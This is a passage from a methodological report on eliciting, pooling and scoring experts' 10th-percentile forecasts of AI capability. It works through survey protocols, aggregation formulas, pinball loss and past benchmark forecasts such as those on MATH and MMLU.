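The organiser should first agree with forecasters on what the question means. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster who helped write the LEAP report, gives an example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. One LEAP question was whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027. Mayland found that the prize's rules require a two-year wait after publication, so he gave a 2% chance for 2027, compared with 40% for 2030. This is one forecaster's experience, not an experiment, but reading the rules together takes little effort and keeps forecasters from answering different questions.

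The next thing to show forecasters is the baseline, meaning the current record, its date and its recent growth. LEAP does this, which keeps forecasters from giving answers below the floor. But a mistaken baseline can mislead the whole panel. When Murphy and colleagues asked about work hours assisted by generative AI, they showed a starting value of 2% from an early version of a study, while the revised version implied about 4.1%. Nobody knows how much higher the panel's 25th-percentile forecast of 9% would have been with the newer figure. To avoid drawing everyone towards one number, the organiser can show the floor alongside projections at several growth rates.

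Forecasters should then write down reasons for a low outcome before they give any numbers. A common method is the pre-mortem, in which they imagine the forecast has failed and explain why. Mayland, forecasting the share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, imagined an accident followed by tougher regulation. His central forecast had the share doubling every year, from 0.27% in late 2024 to 17.3% in 2030. A single year without growth would halve the 2030 figure to about 8.6%.

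The experimental support for this step is indirect. Haran and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people choose between two answers and state their confidence. People became less confident when they first had to consider evidence against their choice. But choosing between two answers is much simpler than making a forecast for 2030. A vivid story about an accident could also make a low outcome seem more likely than it is, so forecasters should also note what would have to happen for each story to come true.

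The fourth step is to ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles before the median. People who state a best guess first may move too little from it when they name a low value, though the evidence is against a large effect. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports three experiments with 550 participants, in which giving a best estimate before or after an interval made no difference to the interval's calibration. Asking for the tails first is still reasonable because it adds no work and follows naturally from a discussion of low outcomes, but organisers shouldn't count on it to correct overconfidence.

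Testing the answer is more promising, since the experiments on formats show that people often give inconsistent answers when they express the same belief in different ways. The organiser can convert a 10th percentile into a bet, an arrival date or a set of scenario probabilities, and ask whether the forecaster still agrees with it. The experiments don't show that resolving an inconsistency gives the forecaster a calibrated 10th percentile.

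Finally, forecasters should be able to revise their answers. Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and whether their forecasts for the separate scenarios fitted their overall forecast. They returned inconsistent answers for revision and, for some checks, removed those left uncorrected. These changes had little effect on the group results. Revision may therefore matter more for one person's 10th percentile than for the median of a large panel, where individual mistakes partly cancel out.

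Payment can support all six steps. LEAP offers prizes for accuracy, whereas Karger's team offered them for well-argued explanations. An organiser who wants honest 10th-percentile estimates could base payment on pinball loss, a scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting their true quantiles.

### What structured protocols add

Engineers, ecologists and health economists often need expert estimates when data are scarce, and they have developed formal protocols for getting them. Three of the best known are SHELF, Cooke's classical model and IDEA.

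SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a workshop led by a facilitator. Each expert first writes down the lowest and highest plausible values alone. They then typically give a median and quartiles, or stack chips on ranges of values to show how likely each range is. After comparing and discussing their answers, they try to agree on a distribution that an impartial observer would accept after hearing the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve and shows the experts what it implies for more extreme values. This last step is the most useful for a 10th percentile, because with quartiles alone the tail depends on which curve is fitted. An expert who sees that the curve gives only a 1% chance of a stall, for example, can object. However, a confident speaker may persuade everyone else to accept a tail that is too thin.

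In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts usually give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for both the quantities the organiser wants to know and a set of test questions. The organiser knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. These questions check the experts' tail estimates. If an expert answers 20 of them, about one true value should fall below her 5th percentiles. Experts who are well calibrated and give informative ranges receive more weight. The method is weaker for AI because good test questions are scarce. Experts already know most past benchmark results, and skill at predicting next month's scores may not carry over to 2030.

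Under IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer alone, see one another's answers, discuss them and then answer again in private. They name a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess without being given a confidence level, then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the limits. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes three small studies of this four-step question. Intervals at the 80% level contained the truth 68.1% of the time, so they were overconfident by 11.9 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 20.3). If the misses divided evenly, about 16% of outcomes fell below the lower limits, instead of the intended 10%. Direct intervals typically do much worse.

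The organiser has to convert the experts' different confidence levels into a common one, and the usual method can give impossible results for time horizons. Suppose an expert gives a lower limit of 5 hours, a best guess of 60 hours and 70% confidence. The 10th percentile is the lower end of an 80% interval, so the organiser multiplies the distance between the best guess and the lower limit by 80/70. In hours, this gives 60 − 55 × 80/70, or about −3 hours. In doublings, the distance increases from 3.6 to 4.1, which gives a 10th percentile of about 3.5 hours. The organiser is still guessing at the shape of the expert's tail, so it is safer to ask her to confirm the result.

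### What surveys of AI forecasters ask

LEAP usually asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Each survey has five or six questions and is meant to take experts 30 to 40 minutes, so there are good reasons to keep the questions simple. But quartiles give little information about the lower tail, so anyone who estimates a 10th percentile from them has to assume the tail's shape. In the stall example from the previous section, the change that cut the 10th percentile from 256 hours to 16 left the 25th percentile at 256 hours.

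Karger and colleagues came closer to what a low-end forecast needs by asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles, as well as the median, on selected questions. Their survey took people eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours. For US economic growth from 2025 to 2029 if AI progress is rapid, for example, the economists' median answers were 1.2% a year for the 10th percentile, 3.3% for the 50th and 5.5% for the 90th. These percentiles concern the economy, but for AI capability itself respondents gave only the probabilities of three scenarios, so the survey provides no 10th percentile on a capability scale. LEAP could fill this gap by asking for one more number, the 10th percentile, on its capability questions.

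### A worked interview

The following interview is an illustration, and the forecaster's numbers are invented. An organiser uses the model question from earlier to ask a forecaster about METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2030. They agree on the rules and note the May 2026 record of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecaster lists two reasons for a low result, a stall and a sharp slowdown in growth. She then gives a 10th percentile of 24 hours, a 90th percentile of 3,000 hours and a median of 250 hours.

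The organiser tests the forecaster's 24-hour estimate by offering her a choice between two bets. One pays $100 if the result is below 24 hours. The other pays $100 if someone draws the only red ball from a bag of ten. Both pay on the same day in 2031, so the wait doesn't make either more attractive. The forecaster prefers the first bet, so she must think a result below 24 hours is more than 10% likely, which means 24 hours is too high for her 10th percentile.

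The organiser lowers the value to 6 hours, and the forecaster now prefers the lottery, so 6 hours is too low. The organiser then tries 12 hours, which is halfway between the two values in doublings. She can't choose at that value, so 12 hours becomes her provisional 10th percentile. The test can mislead if she expects a breach mainly in a recession, when $100 would be worth more to her, because she may then prefer to bet on a breach even at a probability below 10%.

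As the next test, the organiser asks for the date by which she is 90% sure that some system will reach 12 hours. If 12 hours is her 10th percentile for the end of 2030, she should give that date, but she says the end of 2031. When asked about the end of 2030, she says she is 85% sure. That leaves a 15% chance of a result below 12 hours, whereas her bets implied 10%.

The organiser asks the forecaster what she was thinking of each time, because averaging the two figures would hide why they conflict. For the bets, she had considered only the two reasons on her list. When asked about dates, she remembered that developers might keep their best systems away from outside testers, and those systems would not count. She now divides her probability among all the cases.

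| Course of events | Chance | Chance of this and a result below 8 hours | Chance of this and a result below 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Growth slows sharply | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Developers withhold their best systems from testers | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Anything else | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 9% | 13% |

The chance of a result below 8 hours is 9%, and below 12 hours it is 13%, so the 10th percentile lies between them. Ten percent is a quarter of the way from 9% to 13%, and a quarter of the distance from 8 to 12 hours, measured in doublings, gives about 9 hours. The organiser repeats both tests at 9 hours. The forecaster can't choose between the bets, and she is 90% sure that a system will reach 9 hours by the end of 2030.

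This change conflicts with her answer earlier in the interview, when she gave 10 hours as her 10th percentile for the end of 2028. Since the question is about the best result so far, her 10th percentile for 2030 can't be lower than the one for 2028. She realises that she gave the 2028 figure before she thought of withheld systems, and lowers it to 6 hours.

A computer can catch errors of this kind during an online survey. It can flag a 10th percentile below the floor, above the same person's median, or lower for a later date than for an earlier one. It can also flag an 80% horizon longer than the 50% horizon for the same date. It shouldn't correct the answers automatically, because only the forecaster knows which of two conflicting numbers she believes.

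Her median stays at 250 hours, because all the changes involved outcomes already below it. She submits 9 hours as her 10th percentile, along with the 6% chance of a stall and the 4% chance that developers withhold their best systems.

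## Combining many forecasters' low estimates

An organiser who asks thirty forecasters for a 10th percentile usually wants to publish a single figure. That figure will depend heavily on how she combines their answers, and reports often describe quite different methods in nearly the same words.

### Three numbers that sound alike

A report that gives "the experts' 10th percentile" could mean any of these numbers.

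| Number | How to find it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile of the experts' medians | Rank the experts' medians and go one-tenth of the way up the list | Each expert's own uncertainty |
| Median of the experts' 10th percentiles | Rank the experts' 10th percentiles and take the middle one | Disagreement between experts |
| 10th percentile of the pooled distribution | Average the experts' whole distributions and find the value with 10% below it | Neither |

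If every expert gave a median forecast of 60 on some benchmark, the 10th percentile of their medians would be 60, however unsure each expert was. If every expert were instead certain of a single score, but their scores ranged from 20 to 90, the median of their 10th percentiles would be the median forecast. Only the pooled distribution would show a wide range in both cases.

Murphy and colleagues publish all three numbers for some LEAP questions, although at the 25th percentile, the lowest they asked for.

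| Question | 25th percentile of experts' medians | Median of experts' 25th percentiles | 25th percentile of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 9% | 9% | 7.3% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 10% | 10% | 8.4% |

The two 9% figures measure different things. A quarter of the experts had a median forecast of 9% or less, while the median expert gave a 25% chance that the share would be 9% or lower. The figures match because the disagreement among experts was about as large as a typical expert's uncertainty about her own forecast. The pool's figure is lower because the pool includes both the disagreement and the individual uncertainty.

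The gap grows at lower percentiles. Suppose experts' medians are normally distributed around 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and each expert's own distribution is also normal with the same standard deviation. At the 25th percentile, the first two numbers are both 53.3 and the pool gives 50.5. At the 10th, they are both 47.2 and the pool gives 41.9, so the gap nearly doubles.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging values

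Pooling averages probabilities. For any value x, the organiser averages the chances that her n forecasters give to an outcome below x, and then looks for the x at which this average is 10%. Quantile averaging works on the values, so she takes each forecaster's 10th percentile and averages those. With F for a forecaster's cumulative probability and Q for her quantile function, the formulas are

pooling: F(x) = (F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)) / n

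quantile averaging: Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n

Suppose two hypothetical forecasters expect benchmark scores of 40 and 80, and each forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations below its mean, so the forecasters' 10th percentiles are 33.6 and 73.6. Quantile averaging gives 53.6 as the combined 10th percentile.

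The pooled 10th percentile is the score below which the two forecasters put an average probability of 10%. The forecaster who expects 80 gives practically no chance to a score in the 30s, so the other forecaster must put a 20% probability below the pooled percentile. The 20th percentile of a normal distribution lies 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Her mean is 40 and her standard deviation is 5, so the pooled 10th percentile is 40 − 0.84 × 5, or 35.8.

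Both methods produce a distribution with a mean of 60, but quantile averaging produces a single peak at 60, while the pool has peaks at 40 and 80. Quantile averaging puts about 95% of the probability on scores between 50 and 70. Each forecaster gave that range about 2%, so the pool also gives it about 2%.

### Why the forecasters disagree

Suppose the two forecasters disagree because one believes current training methods have reached their limit and the other doesn't. One of them is probably about right, but the organiser can't tell which, and a score near 60 would surprise them both. The pool's 35.8 is then the better 10th percentile. The score would have about a 50% chance of falling below 53.6, since the forecaster who expects 40 is nearly certain it will.

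But the two forecasters might share a theory and differ only because each misread the same data in her own way. If one overestimated the growth rate and the other underestimated it, their errors partly cancel and the truth probably lies between their estimates. In that case, 53.6 is a better estimate than 35.8, which is far too low.

Pooling suits this example better than quantile averaging. If both forecasters were right about their standard deviation of 5 and made independent errors, the difference between their forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 7. A difference of 40 would almost never happen, so at least one of them must be badly overconfident. If they had expected 58 and 62 instead, quantile averaging would still give 53.6 and pooling 53.1, so the organiser could use either.

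In a larger panel, pooling lets a minority determine the low end. Suppose 17 of 20 forecasters give the 80% time horizon a 10th percentile of 250 hours and consider anything under 32 hours impossible. The other three expect a stall and spread their probability evenly on a log scale between 16 and 32 hours. Those three contribute 15% of the pooled probability, so the pooled 10th percentile lies two-thirds of the way up their range on that scale, at about 25 hours. The median of the 20 individual 10th percentiles is 250 hours. Quantile averaging gives about 215 hours using the arithmetic mean, or 167 using the geometric mean.

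This dependence on the scale is a weakness of quantile averaging. Pooling gives 25 hours on either scale. An organiser who averages quantiles of a time horizon should work in doublings, for the same reason that forecasters fit trend lines to its logarithm.

Pooling, however, counts mistakes as genuine beliefs. If a tenth of a panel misread the question and entered figures that were much too low, the pooled 10th percentile would fall to the top of their mistaken range. Murphy and colleagues removed 2 experts and 35 members of the public who answered unusually fast with explanations averaging under ten words. They also dropped answers in which a lower percentile exceeded a higher one. Such checks matter more for a pooled 10th percentile than for a median, which a few bad answers barely move. Organisers can also give more weight to forecasters with good records, if records are available.

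### What happens when calibrated forecasters are pooled

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one, and Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) reported similar results. Murphy and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting as a caution about their own pooled figures.

An outcome's position in a forecaster's distribution is the probability she gave to values below that outcome. If the outcome lands exactly on her 10th percentile, its position is 10%. If she is calibrated, every position from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the outcome falls below her 10th percentile one time in ten.

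Under the pooling formula, the outcome's percentile in the pooled distribution is the average of its percentiles in the individual distributions. An average varies less than the values that go into it, unless those values always move together, so percentiles in the pool cluster closer to 50%. The outcome therefore usually falls in the pool's lower tail less often than it should. The pool is too wide, and its 10th percentile is typically too low.

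Suppose, for example, that the outcome depends equally on two independent, normally distributed influences, growth in compute and progress in algorithms. One forecaster knows how compute will turn out, and the other knows how algorithms will. Each gives the correct distribution for what she doesn't know, so both are calibrated, and the outcome's percentile in one forecast is independent of its percentile in the other. The outcome falls below the pooled 10th percentile only if these two percentiles add up to less than 20%. If we plot one percentile against the other in a square with sides of length 1, that region is a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.2 × 0.2, so the outcome falls below the pooled 10th percentile 2% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

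Quantile averaging doesn't solve the problem here. The average of the two forecasts is closer to the truth than either alone, but its distribution is as wide as theirs, so the outcome falls below its 10th percentile only about 3.5% of the time. Neither method can use the fact that the two forecasters would know the exact outcome if they talked to each other.

The result changes if the forecasters are overconfident, as most people in the interval experiments were. For example, each forecaster might state a standard deviation half as large as it should be.

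| Chance of a breach | One forecaster's 10th percentile | Quantile averaging | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecasters calibrated | 10% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Both state half the correct standard deviation | 26% | 18% | 10% |

In the second row, the extra width from pooling almost exactly cancels the overconfidence. This is a coincidence, and a different degree of overconfidence would give a different figure. Still, it shows that the theorem is a weak objection to pooling in practice, because the theorem assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. The theorem is more useful as a warning against correcting for overconfidence twice. An organiser who lowers each person's 10th percentile to allow for overconfidence, and then pools the results, will probably get an estimate that is too low.

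Both methods depend on forecasters having different information. If 300 forecasters had all read the same reports and overlooked the same cause of slow progress, their low estimates would coincide, and actual capability would fall below the combined estimate as often as below any one forecaster's.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

The choice of method matters most when disagreement is large, and we can measure how large it is. If we pick a forecaster at random and then draw an outcome from her distribution, the variance of the result splits into two parts:

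total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their means

For the forecasters who expect 40 and 80, the variance within forecasters is 25 and the variance between them is 400, so disagreement accounts for 94% of the total. Across all the LEAP questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them.

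Either part alone therefore covers only about half of the variance, so its standard deviation is about 70% of the total. If the distributions are roughly normal, quantile averaging puts the 10th percentile only about 70% as far below the centre as pooling does. With a centre of 60 and a total standard deviation of 20, quantile averaging would give a 10th percentile of about 42, while pooling would give about 34.

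The share due to disagreement varies between questions. For assisted work hours, it rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030, as one might expect when forecasters look further ahead. For sales of AI-discovered drugs, however, it fell from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040.

Variance also gives equal weight to disagreement about high and low outcomes, though only disagreement about low outcomes affects a low estimate. Karger and colleagues combined the answers to their economic survey in both ways. The table shows economists' forecasts of annual US growth from 2025 to 2029.

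| Forecast | Median of 10th percentiles | Pooled 10th percentile | Median of 90th percentiles | Pooled 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All things considered | 1.0% | 0.73% | 4.0% | 4.56% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1.2% | 1.21% | 5.5% | 6.42% |

Under rapid progress, pooling raised the upper figure by almost a percentage point and left the lower one unchanged. The economists apparently disagreed mostly about how high growth might go. A variance split alone would not have shown this, so an organiser interested in the lower tail should compare the two methods at the 10th percentile.

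Karger and colleagues use the median for each percentile as their main result and the pooled distribution to show disagreement. They regard each answer as a noisy estimate, and cite Lichtendahl and his co-authors for evidence that combining forecasts percentile by percentile may be more accurate. This is sensible for economic growth, where disagreement explains only about 16% of the variance in their experts' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about AI capability is larger, and much of it concerns whether current methods will keep working, a kind of dispute that averaging values handles badly. The pooled 10th percentile is therefore probably the better main figure for AI capability in 2030, with the median of the individual 10th percentiles beside it.

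Whichever method the organiser uses, the choice of panel can change the low estimate without changing the median. In February 2026, LEAP gave its panel a shorter version of the economic survey. Economists in both groups had a median growth forecast of 2.5%, but their median 10th percentile was 0.6% in LEAP and 1.0% in the other sample.

### Rebuilding a tail from three answers

Pooling requires whole distributions, but LEAP usually has only quartiles. Murphy and colleagues fill in the rest by fitting a curve to each respondent's quartiles. They use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on a fixed interval, for quantities with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages. For quantities with a limit on only one side, such as investment amounts, they use a gamma distribution, which can have a long tail on the open side.

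Two parameters determine the shape of each curve. The fitting program finds the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve's quartiles and the respondent's three answers. With three answers and only two parameters, the fit is usually close but not exact. The team then mixes the curves, using each respondent's weight in the analysis, and draws random samples from the mixture to estimate its quantiles.

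Murphy and colleagues warn that this requires extrapolation below the 25th percentile and above the 75th, and the results may be less reliable in the tails. The pooled 25th percentile of 7.3% is fairly reliable because it depends mainly on answers forecasters gave, but a pooled 10th percentile from the same data would depend much more on the choice of curve.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate for two common shapes. In a normal distribution, the 25th percentile lies 0.674 standard deviations below the median and the 10th lies 1.282 below it, so the 10th is 1.9 times as far down. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Below its median m, the probability of an outcome under x is

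F(x) = ½ × e^(−(m − x)/b)

where b sets the width. Solving for the distance gives m − x = b × ln(1/(2p)) for the quantile at probability p. That is b × ln 2 for the 25th percentile and b × ln 5 for the 10th. The ratio is ln 5 / ln 2, or 2.3. For someone with a median of 60 and a 25th percentile of 50, the normal shape gives a 10th percentile of 41 and the Laplace shape gives 37.

LEAP's work-hours question shows how much a low estimate can depend on the choice of curve. If one forecaster had given the panel's typical answers of 9%, 18% and 28% for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, a normal curve would put her 10th percentile at about 1%, and a Laplace curve would put it at −3%, which is impossible. If we instead measure distance below the median in halvings, with 9% one halving below 18%, the normal curve gives 4.8% and the Laplace curve gives 3.6%. Beta curves with a median of 18% and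 quartiles near hers give between 3% and 6%. The estimated share in November 2024 was already 4.1%, so the choice of curve determines whether her low estimate implies any growth.

A best-so-far score can't fall, so forecasts of it shouldn't go below the current record. Murphy and colleagues raised any FrontierMath forecast below the 19% record to 19%, but a curve fitted to the corrected forecasts can still extend below it. For example, if someone gives 30% as the 25th percentile and 50% as the median, a normal curve fitted to those answers has a 10th percentile of 12%. The organiser can either fit a curve restricted to the range from 19% to 100%, or move all the probability below 19% up to 19%.

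### Adding the chance of a stall

The normal and Laplace shapes both thin out smoothly towards the low end, so neither can represent a separate chance of a stall.

Suppose the current record on a benchmark is 20, and a forecaster's median for the record at the end of 2030 is 60, with a 25th percentile of 50. Her answers fit a normal distribution with no added chance of a stall, which would put her 10th percentile at 41. They also fit a 12% chance that the record stays at 20 and a 13% chance that it ends up between 20 and 50, which would put her 10th percentile at 20. Her answers therefore show only that her 10th percentile is between 20 and 50.

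One more question would narrow this down a great deal. If the organiser asks for s, the chance that the result stays at the floor, she can fit the curve to the remaining probability. When s is below 10%, the 10th percentile of the whole distribution is the quantile of the no-stall curve at

(0.10 − s) / (1 − s)

The forecaster's answers included the stall, so she needs to adjust the quartiles in the same way before fitting the curve. A normal curve for the rest gives these results.

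| Chance of a stall | 10th percentile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41 |
| 6% | 38 |
| 9% | 33 |
| 12% | 20 |

A panel's pooled chance of a stall is the average of its members' chances. If half the forecasters say 3% and half say 19%, the average is 11%. Because this is above 10%, the pooled 10th percentile is at the floor, even though half the panel thinks a stall is very unlikely. The organiser should therefore publish both the average chance and the spread of answers.

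LEAP's 28% for slow progress can't stand in for that average, since, as titotal pointed out, it is a forecast of panelists' votes.

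## Scoring low-end forecasts and checking their record

A single outcome can't show whether a 10th-percentile forecast was right, because even a perfect forecast leaves a 10% chance that the outcome falls below it. An organiser can score each forecast with a rule that gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting their true estimate, and can count how often outcomes fall below the forecast across many forecasts. Both methods work better with varied outcomes, but nearly all the outcomes AI forecasters have so far come from years of fast progress.

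### Pinball loss

Pinball loss is a penalty whose size depends on which side of the forecast the outcome falls. For a 10th percentile, an outcome above the forecast costs 0.1 for each unit of distance, and an outcome below it costs 0.9. If q is the forecast and y is the outcome,

loss = 0.1 × (y − q) when y is at or above q

loss = 0.9 × (q − y) when y is below q

To see why a forecaster should report her true 10th percentile, suppose she raises q by a tiny amount d. If the outcome is above q, she saves 0.1 × d because her forecast is now closer to it. If the outcome is below q, she pays an extra 0.9 × d. Let F(q) be the probability she gives to outcomes below q. Her expected loss then changes by

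0.9 × d × F(q) − 0.1 × d × (1 − F(q)) = d × (F(q) − 0.1)

When F(q) is less than 10%, this is negative, so raising the forecast reduces her expected loss. When F(q) is more than 10%, lowering the forecast reduces it. Her expected loss is therefore lowest where F(q) is exactly 10%. The same argument works for any other quantile p, with a weight of p on outcomes above the forecast and 1 − p on outcomes below it.

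Suppose two forecasters give 40 and 60 as their 10th percentiles for a benchmark score.

| Outcome | Loss for a forecast of 40 | Loss for a forecast of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0.1 × 54 = 5.4 | 0.1 × 34 = 3.4 |
| 30 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

The forecast of 60 does 2 points better if the score is 94 and 18 points worse if it is 30. With only these two outcomes possible, the two forecasts would be equally good if the chance of 30 were 10%, since 0.1 × 18 equals 0.9 × 2.

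Giving the whole prize to the best score on a few questions encourages forecasters to set their low estimates too high. If the chance of 30 is 15%, the forecast of 40 is better on average, but 60 still scores better 85% of the time. Reducing each forecaster's payment in proportion to their own loss avoids this incentive.

For time horizons, the organiser should measure the loss in doublings. The true 10th percentile minimises expected loss in hours too, but a few very high outcomes would then dominate the average. If the forecast is 12 hours and the outcome is 3,072 hours, eight doublings higher, the loss is 306 in hours and 0.8 in doublings. If the outcome is instead 6 hours, one doubling lower, the loss is 5.4 in hours and 0.9 in doublings. Measured in hours, the loss from the high outcome is about 57 times the loss from the low one.

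A score also needs a baseline. For a best-so-far measure, the obvious one is the record on the day of the forecast, which anyone can look up and submit as a low estimate. LEAP's forecasts of the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 allow such a comparison, though at the 25th percentile. Murphy and colleagues showed panelists a record of 19%, and the median of the experts' 25th percentiles was 23.3%. The actual score was 40.7%. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the loss is 4.4 for the experts' figure and 5.4 for the old record. The public's figure of 20% barely improved on the old record, with a loss of 5.2.

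### Counting breaches

A calibration test compares the number of breaches with the number expected from calibrated forecasts. A forecaster who makes twenty calibrated 10th-percentile forecasts should expect two breaches, but the actual number varies a lot even if the questions are independent.

| True chance of a breach | No breaches in twenty | One to four | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (estimates far too low) | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% |
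| 10% (calibrated) | 12% | 84% | 4% |
| 25% (estimates too high) | 0.3% | 41% | 59% |

If none of twenty outcomes breaches (falls below) its 10th-percentile forecast, that is weak evidence that the forecasts are too low, because a calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance of the same record. The chance drops below 5% only after 29 forecasts without a breach. Counting breaches is also a poor way to catch overconfidence. An organiser who becomes suspicious at five breaches in twenty forecasts will miss about four in ten forecasters whose true breach rate is 25%.

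The problem is much worse for AI benchmarks because their scores rise together. Epoch AI notes that scores on a mathematics benchmark and a computer-use benchmark track scores on three benchmarks of coding, cybersecurity and machine-learning research quite closely, perhaps because all five depend on the same underlying capability. In the extreme case, a forecaster gives 10th percentiles for twenty benchmarks, and all twenty scores fall below them if AI progress stalls, which has a 10% chance, but none do otherwise. She is perfectly calibrated, but she will have either twenty breaches or none, so her twenty forecasts test her calibration no better than one would.

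For less extreme cases, let r be the average correlation between breaches on different questions. The breach rate from n forecasts is then about as precise as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. If r is 0.3, twenty forecasts are worth three. Adding more forecasters doesn't help much, because a hundred people who forecast the same score all depend on one outcome.

Adding questions on other subjects, such as robotics, drug discovery or use at work, helps more, since progress there can disappoint in a year when benchmark scores don't. The organiser can ask for 25th percentiles as well as 10th. Outcomes should fall below calibrated 25th percentiles one time in four, so the chance that none of twenty independent outcomes would do so is only 0.3%. But good 25th percentiles don't guarantee good 10th percentiles, particularly when the probability of a stall is between 10% and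 25%.

### What organisers can score before 2030

The main evidence comes from forecasts with earlier deadlines. LEAP's panelists gave quartiles for FrontierMath and for the share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars at the end of 2027 as well as 2030. In a later wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, and it can score those forecasts early in 2027. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey for 2025 and opened another for 2026.

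On a measure that tracks the best score so far, a 10th-percentile forecast for 2030 can be settled early only if it succeeds. If the record passes a forecaster's 10th percentile in 2027, she has avoided a breach unless a later rescoring lowers the record. If the record is still below it, the forecast stays open until the record passes it or 2030 ends. Until the end of 2030, a tally of settled forecasts will therefore contain no breaches, however bad the forecasts are. The organiser should count every forecast made at the start and report the open ones separately.

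She can sometimes compare scores early too. Once a record has passed 60, a forecast of 60 will beat one of 40 by 2 points wherever it ends up.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Organised forecasting of AI benchmarks has a short history. In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave full probability distributions. They predicted a score of 12.7% for June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the result was 50.3%. Steinhardt (2023) recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that the 2022 results were far out in the upper tail of the forecasts.

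Hypermind's software was partly responsible, because it sometimes limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability, according to a participant's comment under *AI forecasting one year in*. The participant still thought that the 50.3% result would very likely have been above their 95th percentile without the limit. Such a limit also pushes the 10th percentile up towards the median, but it did no visible harm there because the outcomes were so high.

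The 2023 results were more mixed. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. A year later, the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was near his lower tail. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but again gave almost no probability to the actual MMLU result.

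On MATH, the result for June 2023 fell slightly below the crowd's 25th percentile, even after a year in which forecasters had badly underestimated progress. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* lists crowd quartiles of 70.7%, 76.3% and 79.5%, and the result was 69.6%. The eligibility rules probably caused the miss. Steinhardt mentions that the paper behind the 69.6% also contained a method that gained about 10 points more but used training data that the rules didn't allow. Had that method counted, the result would have been well above the 25th percentile.

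In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the AI results that occurred.

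| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One cause was a single unexpected jump in the MATH record, which Google's Minerva model raised from 7% to 50% in July 2022, about when superforecasters were submitting their first forecasts. As Steinhardt points out, their first 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%. That was plainly too low for a forecast two years ahead, since it was only 5 points above the new record. But we can't tell from this whether their 5th percentiles were also too low, because a low result never occurred.

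The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. These forecasts are medians, so we would need the participants' own low percentiles to count the breaches. The tournament collected 5th and 95th percentiles for some quantities, and *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* uses them for AI training efficiency in 2024 and 2030. Scoring such 5th percentiles across AI and climate questions would test forecasters' lower tails more fairly than scoring AI questions alone.

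Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about improbable events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such rules. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no better than trend extrapolation. Predicting no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, though, so that rule's good overall record is no reason to expect AI progress to stall.

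### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey has the most useful published data on individuals' ranges. Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people forecast where several benchmarks and other measures would be at the end of the year. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Respondents were fairly junior and expected fast progress, with half predicting that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They could also add an 80% interval, which in effect gave their 10th and 90th percentiles. Epoch AI compared the answers with the outcomes.

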